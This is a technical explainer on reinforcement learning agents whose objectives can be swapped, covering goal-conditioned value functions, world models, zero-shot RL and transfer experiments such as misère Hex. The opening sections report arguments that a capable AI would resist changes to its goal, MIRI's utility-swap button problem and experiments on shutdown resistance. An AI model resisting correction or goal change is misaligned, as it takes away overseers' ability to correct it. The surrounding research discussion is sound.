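# Reinforcement learning agents whose objective can be swapped: goal-conditioned policies, world models and the separation of goals from competence

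## Policies, rewards, value functions and world models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The reward defines the agent's goal. Usually an engineer fixes one reward and trains the agent to be good at that one task. Some designs allow the goal to change. One kind of agent takes its goal as an input, along with its view of the current situation, so a user can specify a different goal later. Another kind learns to predict the effects of its actions, keeps a separate estimate of reward, and uses both to choose what to do. In principle, either kind can take on a new goal without losing any of its skill.

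Whether that holds in practice matters to people who worry that a capable AI system could acquire and keep a goal nobody intended. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction has one right answer, because there is only one reality to check it against, but steering has a free parameter, the destination. For example, two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and want opposite things. On this view, further training automatically improves a system's predictions but has no comparable effect on its goal.

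*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces other parts of the same companion, adds that a capable system has a reason to resist a change of goal, because the change makes its present goal less likely to be achieved. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied a toy version in which a button switches an AI from one utility function (a scoring of outcomes) to another. Code that swaps the functions is easy to write, but no proposal at MIRI's workshops succeeded in describing an AI that would leave the button alone while still running the first function. The researchers concluded that an AI's steering ability is hard to damage, much as its probabilities are. One commenter on the piece takes later experiments on shutdown resistance as evidence against any general tendency to keep goals, but other commenters disagree.

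In the toy problem, the goal is a separate item that a program can exchange. Real systems may not have such an item, and according to the companion, they need not contain cleanly separate modules for prediction and steering. Reinforcement learning agents are useful for studying this separation because their designers specify which part should hold the goal. Anyone with the code can change that part and measure the effect on the rest.

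### An environment with no goal in it

The standard mathematical model for these agents is the Markov decision process, which consists of an environment and an objective. The environment alone is a *controlled Markov process*, and its definition doesn't rank any state above another. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines this process by the states $S$ that can occur, the actions $A$ open to the agent, and the transition function $P_{ss'}(a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

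In a small example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells. The state is the cell it occupies, and the actions are left and right. Every move succeeds, except that pushing against an end wall leaves the agent where it is. A table of ten entries, one for each pair of cell and action, describes the whole environment.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left leads to | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
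| Right leads to | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) likewise defines an environment as a Markov decision process without the reward function, and a task as one without the transition model. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) uses notation that makes this separation explicit for agents that work in multiple environments. The transition probabilities carry a label $e$ for the environment, while the reward and the policy carry a label $g$ for the task. For example, a kitchen's physics are the same whether a robot is fetching a cup or wiping the counter.

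### Reward and discount

Adding an objective turns the corridor into a decision problem. A *reward function* specifies the objective by assigning a number to each transition. Suppose the agent receives 1 for entering a chosen goal cell and 0 for every other move. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, calls such problems goal-conditioned Markov decision processes.

Many objectives fit the format less neatly. If an agent in the video game Minecraft is told to shear a sheep for wool, one frame of video may not show whether it has done so. The designers of one such system therefore trained a reward model that takes in the last several frames and the text of the instruction. All of this rests on the reward hypothesis, the proposition that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical signal. According to the overview, whether the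 hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

The second ingredient is the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The agent's *return* from time $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded rewards, the sum stays finite even if the interaction never ends. Discounting also makes a positive reward worth more the sooner it arrives. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. In the corridor $\gamma$ is 0.9, which is equivalent to assuming a one-in-ten chance at each step that the interaction ends.

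It is not obvious whether the discount belongs to the environment or the objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes it in both the environment and the task, while Richens and colleagues leave it out of the environment. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a practical reason to count it as part of the objective, which is that the discount can then end an episode without changing the environment. The classical way to end an episode is an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where it receives no reward. Ending the corridor episode at cell 5 this way would require changing the table so that "left" from cell 5 leads back to cell 5. If the goal then moved to cell 1, two entries would change, so the environment would no longer be independent of the goal. White instead lets the discount vary from one transition to another and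 sets it to zero on the transition that ends the episode. The agent receives its reward of 1 on entering the goal cell, later rewards count for nothing, and all ten entries of the table stay the same.

White's taxi example shows how much changing the discount alone can affect behaviour. A taxi on a grid must collect a passenger and deliver them to another platform. Most steps give a reward of −1, and turns carry a small extra penalty that doubles once the passenger is aboard. White first used a discount of 0.1 at pickup and 0.99 everywhere else. The resulting policy approached the passenger from a direction that saved turns afterwards, for a total reward of −7.7. When the discount at pickup was set to zero, with the same grid and rewards, penalties after pickup no longer affected the policy. The taxi then minimised its turns on the way to the passenger but made more of them later, for a total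 reward of −8.

### Value functions and the Bellman equation

A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting. It maps each state (and the goal, if the agent takes one) to an action or to a probability for each action. The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from there. The best achievable values satisfy a recursive condition, the *Bellman equation*:

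$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left( R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V^*(s')\right] \right)$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. An optimal policy picks an action that maximizes this sum.

When the goal is at cell 5 of the corridor, a step right from cell 4 earns 1 and ends the episode, so cell 4 has value 1. From cell 3, the best move earns nothing now and leads to cell 4, so cell 3 has value 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Cell 2 has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and cell 1 has value 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. If the goal is at cell 1 instead, the values run in the opposite direction, from 1 at cell 2 down to 0.729 at cell 5.

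| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value, goal at cell 5 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | – |
| Optimal value, goal at cell 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

The table of moves is the same in both cases, but the values are reversed. If the goal moved to cell 1 and the agent kept using the first row of values, it would walk the wrong way from every cell between the two ends.

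Values also depend on the dynamics. If the goal stays at cell 5 but a wall is added between cells 3 and 4, the values of cells 1, 2 and 3 drop to zero, because the agent can no longer reach the goal from them. Values depend on the policy as well. Without the wall, an agent that flips a fair coin at every step has values of about 0.27, 0.34, 0.47 and 0.71 in cells 1 to 4, well below the optimal ones.

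White's version of the Bellman equation for a fixed policy makes the mixture explicit:

$$v_\pi(s) = r_\pi(s) + \sum_{s'} P_{\pi,\gamma}(s,s')\, v_\pi(s')$$

Here $r_\pi$ is the reward averaged over the policy's actions and their outcomes. Each entry of $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ sums, over the actions, the product of the probability that the policy chooses the action, the probability that the action leads to $s'$, and the discount on that transition. So the dynamics and the policy affect both terms, and so does the objective, through the reward in $r_\pi$ and the discount in $P_{\pi,\gamma}$. The result is a single number per state, which is not enough to determine how much each of the three contributed. For example, a value of 0.9 in cell 3 is compatible with a goal at either end.

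A value function is defined for one objective, so more data or a larger network will not remove its dependence on that objective. Designers can add the goal as a second input, as in universal value function approximators. One network can then represent both rows of the table, but each row still combines the layout of the corridor with the position of its goal.

### Learning with and without a model

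So far the transition table has been known, but an agent usually has to learn. Methods differ mainly in what they learn. *Model-free* methods learn a value function or a policy directly from experience. *Model-based* methods use a predictive model of the environment, typically a learned one, to choose actions or improve a policy.

A model-free agent that acts from values needs a little more than $V$. Knowing that cell 4 is worth 1 and cell 2 is worth 0.81 does not help an agent in cell 3 that has no idea which action leads where. The common remedy is the action-value function $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method, nudges the estimate after every step towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

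$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose the learning rate $\eta$ is 1, every estimate starts at zero, and the agent repeatedly walks from cell 1 to cell 5. The first walk changes only the estimate for "right" in cell 4, which becomes 1. The second raises the estimate for "right" in cell 3 to 0.9, the third raises it in cell 2 to 0.81, and the fourth raises it in cell 1 to 0.729. The agent now behaves perfectly, but it has stored only the value of each move, not which cell the move leads to. If the goal moves to cell 1, the agent has to learn new values from further experience, starting from estimates that favour the wrong direction. Policy-based methods, which adjust the policy itself to raise the expected return, have much the same limitation. The agent learns what to do in each cell to reach the old goal, but doesn't separately learn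 what its actions cause.

A model-based agent stores a world model. Zhu uses this term broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports prediction or decisions. Richens and colleagues define it more narrowly, as an approximation $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of the transition function with bounded error. Their definition is better suited to the question of whether goals can be separated from competence. *Planning* means choosing actions by comparing the outcomes the model predicts. In model predictive control, a common form of planning, the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and plans again from the resulting state.

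Suppose the agent stands in cell 3 and plans two steps ahead. The model predicts that right-right ends in cell 5, left-left ends in cell 1, and the two mixed sequences return to cell 3. If the goal is cell 5, right-right scores 0.9 and the others score zero, but if the goal is cell 1, left-left scores 0.9. A transition model can be free of the objective in the sense that changing the goal changes the scores but not the predictions.

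From cell 2, however, the same planner can get no further than cell 4 in two steps, so every plan misses cell 5 and scores zero. A longer horizon would fix this in a corridor, but it takes a lot of computation in a large environment. The usual remedy is to add a learned value for the state where the plan stops. Cell 4 has a value of 1, so moving right twice from cell 2 scores 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, which is the correct optimal value. But the value of cell 4 was learned for the goal at cell 5, so it becomes wrong when the goal moves. How easily the goal can be changed therefore depends largely on what a particular design learns along with the dynamics. Dreamer learns a reward predictor alongside its world model, and MuZero goes further and trains the model itself to predict value.

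The objective can also affect a learned model by shaping the experience it is trained on. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) lists ten desirable properties for agents that keep learning. It treats predicting outcomes and comparing them as separate properties, partly because one can fail without the other. It also notes that an agent's current policy determines which states it encounters, so poor exploration limits the evidence available when conditions change. For example, an agent that always starts in cell 3 and soon learns to head for cell 5 will rarely see cells 1 and 2 again. Its transition table contains no goal, but the entries for those two cells are based mostly on what the agent tried before it learned to go right.

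## What counts as swapping an agent's objective

A *swap* replaces an agent's objective and keeps its other learned parts, as when the corridor's goal moves from cell 5 to cell 1. Swaps can differ in where the new objective enters the agent, what range of objectives the agent accepts, how much work follows the change, and how much return the swapped agent fails to earn.

### Place, range and loss

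The robot system in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) takes its objective as a photograph of the desired result. A planner tries out sequences of arm movements in a world model trained on video and picks the one whose predicted latent state is closest to that of the photograph. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets the user type an instruction instead. Its model predicts the future in the representation space of a pretrained video-language model, and the planner scores each prediction by its similarity to the text. This system solved 87% of 288 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions and scenes, while ten robot policies fine-tuned for the purpose averaged 22%.

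Where the objective enters an agent limits which objectives it can be given. A photograph can show where a cup should end up, but not that the arm should move slowly on the way. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) notes that an agent trained to reach goal states cannot handle dense rewards, which give informative scores across many states. For example, an agent that accepts any cell of a five-cell corridor as its goal cannot be given a different reward for each cell.

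The *loss after a swap* is the gap between the best achievable return on the new objective and the return the swapped agent obtains. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, define a version of it for agents that work from an approximate copy $\hat r$ of the new reward $r$:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r,\hat r) = V_r^{\pi_r} - V_r^{\pi_{\hat r}}$$

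Here $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the true reward and $\pi_{\hat r}$ is the best policy for the copy. We score both with the true reward. Suppose the goal moves to cell 1 and an agent in cell 3 keeps walking right. The best achievable return is 0.9 and the agent gets nothing, so the loss is 0.9. But if the agent walks left because its copy wrongly gives cell 1 a reward of 5, the loss is zero, because an accurate copy would have led to the same behaviour.

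In large environments nobody knows the best achievable return, so researchers usually compare against an agent trained directly on the new reward. The best method that Touati and colleagues tested reached 85% of that agent's performance when it learned from good data. A shortfall after a swap may come from weak skills rather than from the change of objective. The *V-JEPA 2* arm succeeded in 65% of its attempts to grasp a cup but only 25% of its attempts to grasp a box, because boxes require more precise control of the gripper. It would therefore do badly at any new objective that involves grasping a box.

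### Five kinds of work, from cheap to expensive

| Work after the change | In the corridor, when the goal moves to cell 1 | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding in a new input | Set the goal input to "cell 1" | Once |
| Fitting reward weights | Label cells with their new rewards and solve for the weights | Once |
| Planning afresh | Score sequences of moves by whether they reach cell 1 | Every decision |
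| Retraining a policy inside the model | Practise on imagined walks through the stored table | Once |
| Gathering new data | Walk the real corridor until the reward turns up | Once |

A new input costs almost nothing, because the agent runs the same network as before. Fitting weights takes a little more. The agent describes each state $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and approximates the new reward by a weighted sum of them. Linear regression finds the weights:

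$$z_r = \arg\min_z\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[(r(s) - z^\top \phi(s))^2\right]$$

The computation is small, but it needs a set of states with reward labels, as Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*. If the agent sees only images, someone may have to judge whether each image shows success. Regression also minimises the average error, so when few states have a high reward, it may fit the other states well and get those few wrong. Tu and colleagues therefore start from the regression's answer and adjust the weights by gradient descent to separate high-reward states from low-reward ones. This improved results on 42 of 45 dense-reward tasks in a humanoid benchmark, with negligible extra computation and no change to the policy network.

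Planning takes more computation because the agent has to do it at every decision. The *V-JEPA 2* planner took 16 seconds per action. With Cosmos, a video-generation model, planning took four minutes per action, so picking up an object and placing it elsewhere would take over an hour. The computation needed is falling. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a pushing task on which a planner succeeded 96% of the time when it scored 9,000 candidate sequences each time it planned, and did equally well with 2,400. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) trained a network to improve plans directly. This method matched or beat existing planners while using a thousandth of the simulated sequences that the strongest of them needed.

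Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, retrained the policy instead. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explores without reward and builds a world model. When given a reward function, it fits a reward predictor to its stored experience, then trains a new policy and value function on sequences generated by the world model. This training delays the start, but the finished policy acts without searching. For an objective that the agent will pursue for months, retraining could easily take less compute overall than planning.

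Collecting new data is usually the most demanding requirement, because the agent has to act in the real environment, possibly badly, before it has learned what to do. How demanding it is depends on how much data the agent needs. In the method of Rupf and colleagues, the agent chooses its behaviour to learn the reward weights quickly, and needs only a handful of episodes and very little computation. The ranking is therefore rough, and it combines computing time with time spent acting in the environment.

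### Instant extraction and the border of "zero-shot"

Researchers disagree about which of these procedures count as "zero-shot". Sekar and colleagues apply the term to retraining inside the world model, because the agent collects no new data for the task. *DINO-WM* (2024) and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) apply it to planning. Touati and colleagues exclude both retraining and planning, because they require an agent to produce a good policy for a new reward through "only elementary computations". They call a method truly zero-shot only if it receives the reward as an explicit function. If the agent has to infer the reward from labelled samples, they call the method "few-shot, zero-planning". Jeen, in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), defines the term more broadly, requiring an agent to handle a new task or domain with "zero practice shots", which includes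 changes to the environment as well as to the reward.

Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, try to make the computational limit precise. They rule out fine-tuning and planning because both create policies that the agent's learned representation did not already contain. For the remaining methods, they propose a test called *instant extraction*, which requires that the computation needed to obtain a policy not grow with the number of policies the agent has stored. An agent that keeps separate predictions for each policy in a library fails, because it handles a new reward by evaluating every stored policy and taking the action that looks best under any of them. This takes a hundred times as much work with 1,000 policies as with ten. An agent with a single network that takes reward weights as an input passes, because it runs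 that network only once, however many behaviours the network can produce.

Di Ventura and colleagues treat instant extraction as the strict end of a scale. Searching a library of existing behaviours only selects among them and may be quick, so they leave open when such a search stops being zero-shot. The criterion depends on how the computation grows rather than the total amount, so a regression over a million labelled states would meet it, but a search through three stored policies would not.

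No definition settles how separate the goal is from the rest of the agent. A workable convention is to call an agent zero-shot if it performs a new task without further training on that task. An agent that only makes a new plan for the task is then zero-shot, but Plan2Explore is not, because it retrains. Both can still count as swapping the objective, as long as it is clear which part of the agent stays the same. Plan2Explore keeps its world model and replaces its policy.

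### Changes that resemble a swap

Fine-tuning continues to train the network that holds the agent's skill and, unlike Plan2Explore, keeps nothing fixed. If a robot learns to wipe tables after a week of extra training, its success shows that the old network was a useful starting point, but not that the old skill could serve the new goal unchanged.

Choosing from a fixed list of tasks is also a limited form of swapping. A robot trained on ten numbered tasks can switch from task 3 to task 7 without retraining, but its designers chose both objectives before training, and there is no number for an eleventh. Switching among the ten is little evidence of whether the robot could pursue an objective its designers had not thought of, which is usually the more interesting question.

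A test of whether an agent's objective can be swapped needs two objectives that require different behaviour from the same starting point. *DINO-WM* includes examples where the planner starts from the same state and receives different goal images. Rewording an instruction does not change the objective. "Fetch the cup" and "bring me the cup" specify the same outcome, so a robot that obeys both has shown that it understands paraphrase. Similarly, doubling every reward in the corridor changes all the values but none of the best moves.

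### A lookup table, an ignored input and a chess program told to lose

A corridor agent could consist of two stored policies, "always go right" for a goal at cell 5 and "always go left" for a goal at cell 1. It takes the goal as an input, responds immediately and loses no performance on either goal. It even passes the test of instant extraction, because looking up the policy for a goal takes the same time however many policies are stored.

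But the two policies share no knowledge of the corridor. If a door appeared between cells 3 and 4, each policy would have to learn separately how to open it. The table also has no policy for a goal at cell 3. Touati and colleagues observe that zero-shot reinforcement learning is easy if one ignores practicality, since one could list all possible rewards to some precision and learn the best policy for each. With ten reward levels per cell, the corridor's list would have 100,000 entries, and each extra cell would multiply that number by ten. A practical agent has to exploit what the tasks have in common. For example, knowing how to get from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c* helps in getting from *a* to *c*.

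The next agent is a single network with a goal input, but the goal was cell 5 throughout its training. Nothing in training rewarded it for using the input, and it learned to walk right regardless of the input. It performs its original task perfectly, but it still walks right when the input changes to cell 1. A test could miss this if the agent always starts in cell 1 and the test goals are cells 4 and 5, because walking right reaches both. Larger systems can ignore their instructions for similar reasons.

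AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is a harder case because it has a perfect model, the rules of the game. It combines these rules with a neural network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the network has two outputs. One suggests moves, and the other, trained to predict who wins, estimates the value of a position. A tree search uses both to decide which lines to explore and how to rate them.

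If the score for finished games is reversed, the program should try to get checkmated. The rules still predict every position correctly, and any line that reaches checkmate gets the right new score. But most lines stop long before that, where the search relies on the network's value estimate, which still rates winning positions highly. The network's move suggestions also steer the search towards strong moves. The program will probably play to win until its search can reach the end of the game. With unlimited search, it would pursue the new objective perfectly because it would never need the network.

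Reversing the sign of the value estimate would not fully repair this, because the estimate describes games in which both sides try to win. If it gives a player who is a queen ahead a 95% chance of winning, that player has a 95% chance of failing to lose, as long as both sides keep playing well. But a player who wants to lose can give the queen away, so the reversed estimate is too low. The correct value depends on a policy that the network has never learned.

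AlphaZero's history does not test this. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports training a separate instance for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, but the board and the moves change along with the objective. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) includes a closer case, a chess variant in which stalemate counts as a win. The moves stay the same, but the researchers trained the program from scratch for this variant too.

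*Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) tests transfer between variants of Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. In misère Hex, making the connection loses. An AlphaZero-style program trained on the standard 11×11 game lost all 300 games of misère Hex it played against a program trained for that variant, although both searched with 800 iterations per move using the exact rules of misère Hex. A misère program playing standard Hex also won no games. But the standard 11×11 program won every game on 13×13 and 19×19 boards against programs trained on those boards, which had completed fewer rounds of training because large boards are slow to simulate.

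A score of zero does not prove that the old network steered the search toward bad moves, since a program whose network gave no useful guidance would also lose to a trained one. The 19×19 program also won no games on smaller boards, where the objective was unchanged. But the 11×11 program was clearly a strong player, and it could not win once the objective was reversed.

Some of what the program had learned was still useful. After another 20 hours of training on misère Hex, it won 98% of its games against a program trained for 20 hours on misère Hex alone. When the researchers reset the final layers before this extra training, it still won 93%, so much of the benefit probably came from earlier layers. The 19×19 program won only 3% after the same extra training without a reset.

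| Agent | Input for the objective | Model free of the objective | Competent after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Yes | No | Yes, for its two goals |
| Network that ignores its goal | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program told to lose | Yes, in the scoring of finished games | Yes, the rules | No |

Having an input for the objective, having a model free of the objective, and staying competent after a change are therefore three separate properties. The lookup table stays competent without any model. The chess program has a perfect model but fails, because the new objective enters only at the end of the game and both outputs of the network still reflect the old one. Someone reading the code could find where to enter a new objective, but would have to change it and measure how much the agent's performance drops to know whether it stays competent.

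## Value functions and policies that take the goal as an input

The chess program that was told to lose failed because its network had learned to value positions for only one objective. A natural remedy is to give the network the goal as an extra input and train it on many goals. The idea dates from the early 1990s, when researchers still stored values in tables.

### Distances to every goal

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced an algorithm called DG learning for agents whose goal keeps changing. It estimates $DG(s,a,g)$, the expected number of steps from state $s$ to goal $g$ if the agent takes action $a$ first and acts optimally afterwards. The distance is zero when $s = g$, and otherwise

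$$DG(s,a,g) = 1 + \sum_{s'} P_{ss'}(a)\,\min_{a'} DG(s',a',g)$$

The agent looks up the table entries for its current state and goal and takes the action with the smallest distance. For the five-cell corridor, the table has 50 entries, one for each combination of cell, action and goal.

One step of experience can improve the estimates for every goal, whichever goal the agent was pursuing. Suppose the agent moves right from cell 3 to cell 4 and already knows the distances from cell 4. Cell 5 is one step from cell 4, so the agent records that moving right from cell 3 reaches cell 5 in two steps. Cell 1 is three steps from cell 4, so the same move reaches cell 1 in four. Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, reports that this method learned to reach changing goals with an order of magnitude less data than Q-learning.

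The table grows with the square of the number of states, so a thousand states and four actions need four million entries. Kaelbling addressed this by choosing some states as landmarks. An agent with a distant goal aims for the next landmark on the way, and needs detailed distances only for its neighbourhood. On a small grid, this version ran over three times as fast and learned more quickly at first, but ultimately reached goals slightly less efficiently.

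*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) applied a similar idea to a mobile robot with many sensors. It runs a large number of independent learners, called demons. Each demon learns a *general value function*, defined by four functions: a policy, a reward, a rule for when to stop, and a final reward on stopping. One demon might predict the light level at the end of a wall, while another learns a policy for reaching a bright spot. Because all the demons learn from the same stream of experience, they need *off-policy* learning, which estimates the value of one policy from actions chosen by another.

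The demons all learn from the robot's experience, but they don't share what they learn. A goal without a demon has no value function, so Horde has the same weakness as the lookup table that stores one policy per goal.

### Universal value function approximators

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the collection of demons with a single network. A universal value function approximator (UVFA) takes a state and a goal and estimates the best achievable value for that pair:

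$$V(s,g;\theta) \approx V^*_g(s), \qquad Q(s,a,g;\theta) \approx Q^*_g(s,a)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which are the same for all goals. Each goal has its own reward $R_g$ and its own discount $\gamma_g$, and these define the values that the network should learn:

$$Q^*_g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R_g(s,a,s') + \gamma_g(s')\,V^*_g(s')\right]$$

If the goal is a state, the reward and discount follow the same convention as in the corridor. A goal can also be a region or a description of another reward function, as long as the network receives it in a form it can use.

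Schaul and colleagues compared two architectures. The *concatenated* network joins the state and the goal into one long input and passes it through ordinary layers. The *two-stream* network processes them separately. One part turns the state into a list of numbers $\phi(s)$, called an embedding, another turns the goal into an embedding $\psi(g)$ of the same length, and a simple function such as the dot product combines them:

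$$V(s,g) = \phi(s)^\top \psi(g)$$

When goals are themselves states, the two streams can share their first layers, so what the network learns about a state also helps when that state is the goal.

The two-stream design allows a shortcut in training when the true values are known for many pairs of state and goal. Schaul and colleagues arrange these values in a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They then factorize the matrix by finding a short list of numbers for each row and each column, so that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list approximates the entry where they meet. One network learns to produce the row's list from the state, and the other learns to produce the column's list from the goal. In a small grid world, this was about ten times faster than training the whole network directly on the values.

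An agent rarely has access to true values. It can get estimates from a Horde of demons and factorize them, or it can *bootstrap*, using the network's own estimate for the next state as part of the target. The bootstrapping update is the Q-learning rule with the goal as an extra input and that goal's own reward and discount.

Bootstrapping tends to become unstable when a network must also generalize across goals. Schaul and colleagues controlled this instability by replacing the dot product of the state and goal embeddings with a function of the distance between them, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1. The agent did not learn to behave optimally, but it generalized well if training covered at least about a quarter of the possible pairs of state and goal.

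### The original tests on held-out goals

Schaul and colleagues scored behaviour from 0% for random actions to 100% for optimal ones. In some tests, the network had been trained on the state and the goal separately but never together. Behaviour got worse only gradually as they withheld more of the values from training. It also became optimal before the value estimates were fully accurate, because an agent only needs the best action to have the highest estimate.

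In the next experiment, set in a seven-by-seven room with deadly lava, the network was trained on a random half of the possible goals and tested on the other half. Its estimates for the held-out goals were still good enough to be useful. These goals were scattered among the training goals, so most had close neighbours in the training set.

A harder test used a maze of four rooms, with all the training goals in three rooms and the test goals in the fourth. Policy quality on the test goals was 24% (± 8 points). The fourth room's cells had appeared as states during training, and the shared layers let the network use some of what it had learned about them when they became goals. The policy was likely to reach these goals, but its behaviour was still much closer to random than to optimal.

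In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each goal was to eat one pellet, given by its screen coordinates. Schaul and colleagues trained a universal value function approximator (UVFA) on the value functions of 29 "demons", learners that each handled a single pellet. For five other pellets, the UVFA produced plausible value maps, similar to those that separate demons had learned. The researchers did not measure how well an agent played with these maps.

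In a three-room lava world, a network already trained on other goals performed well on new ones after 1,000 samples of extra training, while a network trained from scratch needed 100,000. Much of the old learning may therefore be reusable even when the network performs badly on a new goal without extra training.

### Learning from failed episodes

A goal-conditioned agent still has to reach some goals before it can learn from reward. *Hindsight experience replay* gets around this by changing the goal after the episode. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, proposed the following procedure:

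1. The agent receives a goal, acts for one episode and stores every transition along with that goal.
2. The algorithm picks a state that the agent did reach, such as the last one.
3. It stores the same transitions again with the reached state as the goal, and recalculates the rewards.
4. An off-policy method trains the network on both versions.

Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 3 with cell 5 as its goal but walks left twice. It earns no reward and learns almost nothing about reaching cell 5. If the goal is changed to cell 1 afterwards, the same walk succeeds and its last step earns a reward of 1. The agent learns from this how to get from cell 2 to cell 1, and further training on the stored transitions teaches it to reach cell 1 from cell 3 as well.

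Relabelling is possible because the goal influences which actions the agent chooses, but not what those actions cause. It is Kaelbling's update for all goals, restricted to a small selection of them.

The original demonstration used a string of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until the string matches a target. A 40-bit string has about a trillion possible values, so an agent that explores at random will almost never reach the target. A standard deep Q-network solved the task for up to 13 bits, and the same network with relabelling solved it for up to 50.

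Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at the target. The learning algorithm solved none of these tasks without relabelling, but solved all of them almost perfectly with it. To make the lifting task easier, half of its training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. Relabelling with states from later in the same episode worked best. Agents also learned faster when they trained on many goals, even if the researchers cared about only one.

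At first, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials on a physical robot. It had learned from exact positions, and small errors in the camera's estimate of the box's position made it fail. After retraining with noise added to the positions, it succeeded in all five.

### Value as similarity

If reaching a goal is the only thing that earns reward, the value of an action is closely related to the probability of ending up at the goal. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used this to learn values without any reward signal. One network embeds a state and action as $\phi(s,a)$, another embeds a possible future state as $\psi(g)$, and their dot product measures how well the two match:

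$$f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g)$$

Training is a guessing game. For each state and action in the data, the algorithm draws one state that came later in the same episode, with near futures more likely than distant ones, and one state at random from all the data. The networks learn to give the real future a high score and the random state a low one. At the optimum,

$$\exp f^*(s,a,g) = \frac{Q_g(s,a)}{p(g)}$$

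where $Q_g(s,a)$ is the discounted probability of visiting $g$ after taking $a$ in $s$, and $p(g)$ is how common $g$ is in the data overall. Since $p(g)$ is the same for every action, it does not affect which action looks best. For example, suppose cell 5 accounts for 30% of sampled futures after a step right from cell 3, for 6% after a step left, and for 15% of all the data. The ratios are 2 and 0.4, so the agent steps right.

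Eysenbach and colleagues tested this method and others on two robot tasks using camera images, pushing a puck and moving an object between bins. Only this method made any progress, and it succeeded less than half the time. When they adapted it to learn from a fixed set of recorded data, it beat all the earlier methods they compared it with on five of six maze tasks.

The goal affects only $\psi(g)$, so a user can replace the goal without changing $\phi(s,a)$. The separation is incomplete, however, because $\phi$ describes what followed an action under the policies that collected the data. Those policies pursued a mixture of goals, and the estimate averages over them. If the agent in the data usually turned back at cell 4, cell 5 will seem hard to reach from cell 3 even though it is two steps away. Successor features predict future features under a given policy, so they depend on that policy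 in the same way.

### Asking the corridor network for goal 3

A UVFA has a separate input for the goal, but its weights hold values, which combine the goal with the dynamics. The table shows the correct values for the corridor, including the column for goal 3, which a network trained on goals 1, 2, 4 and 5 never sees.

| Starting cell | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 (unseen) | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
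| 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | – |

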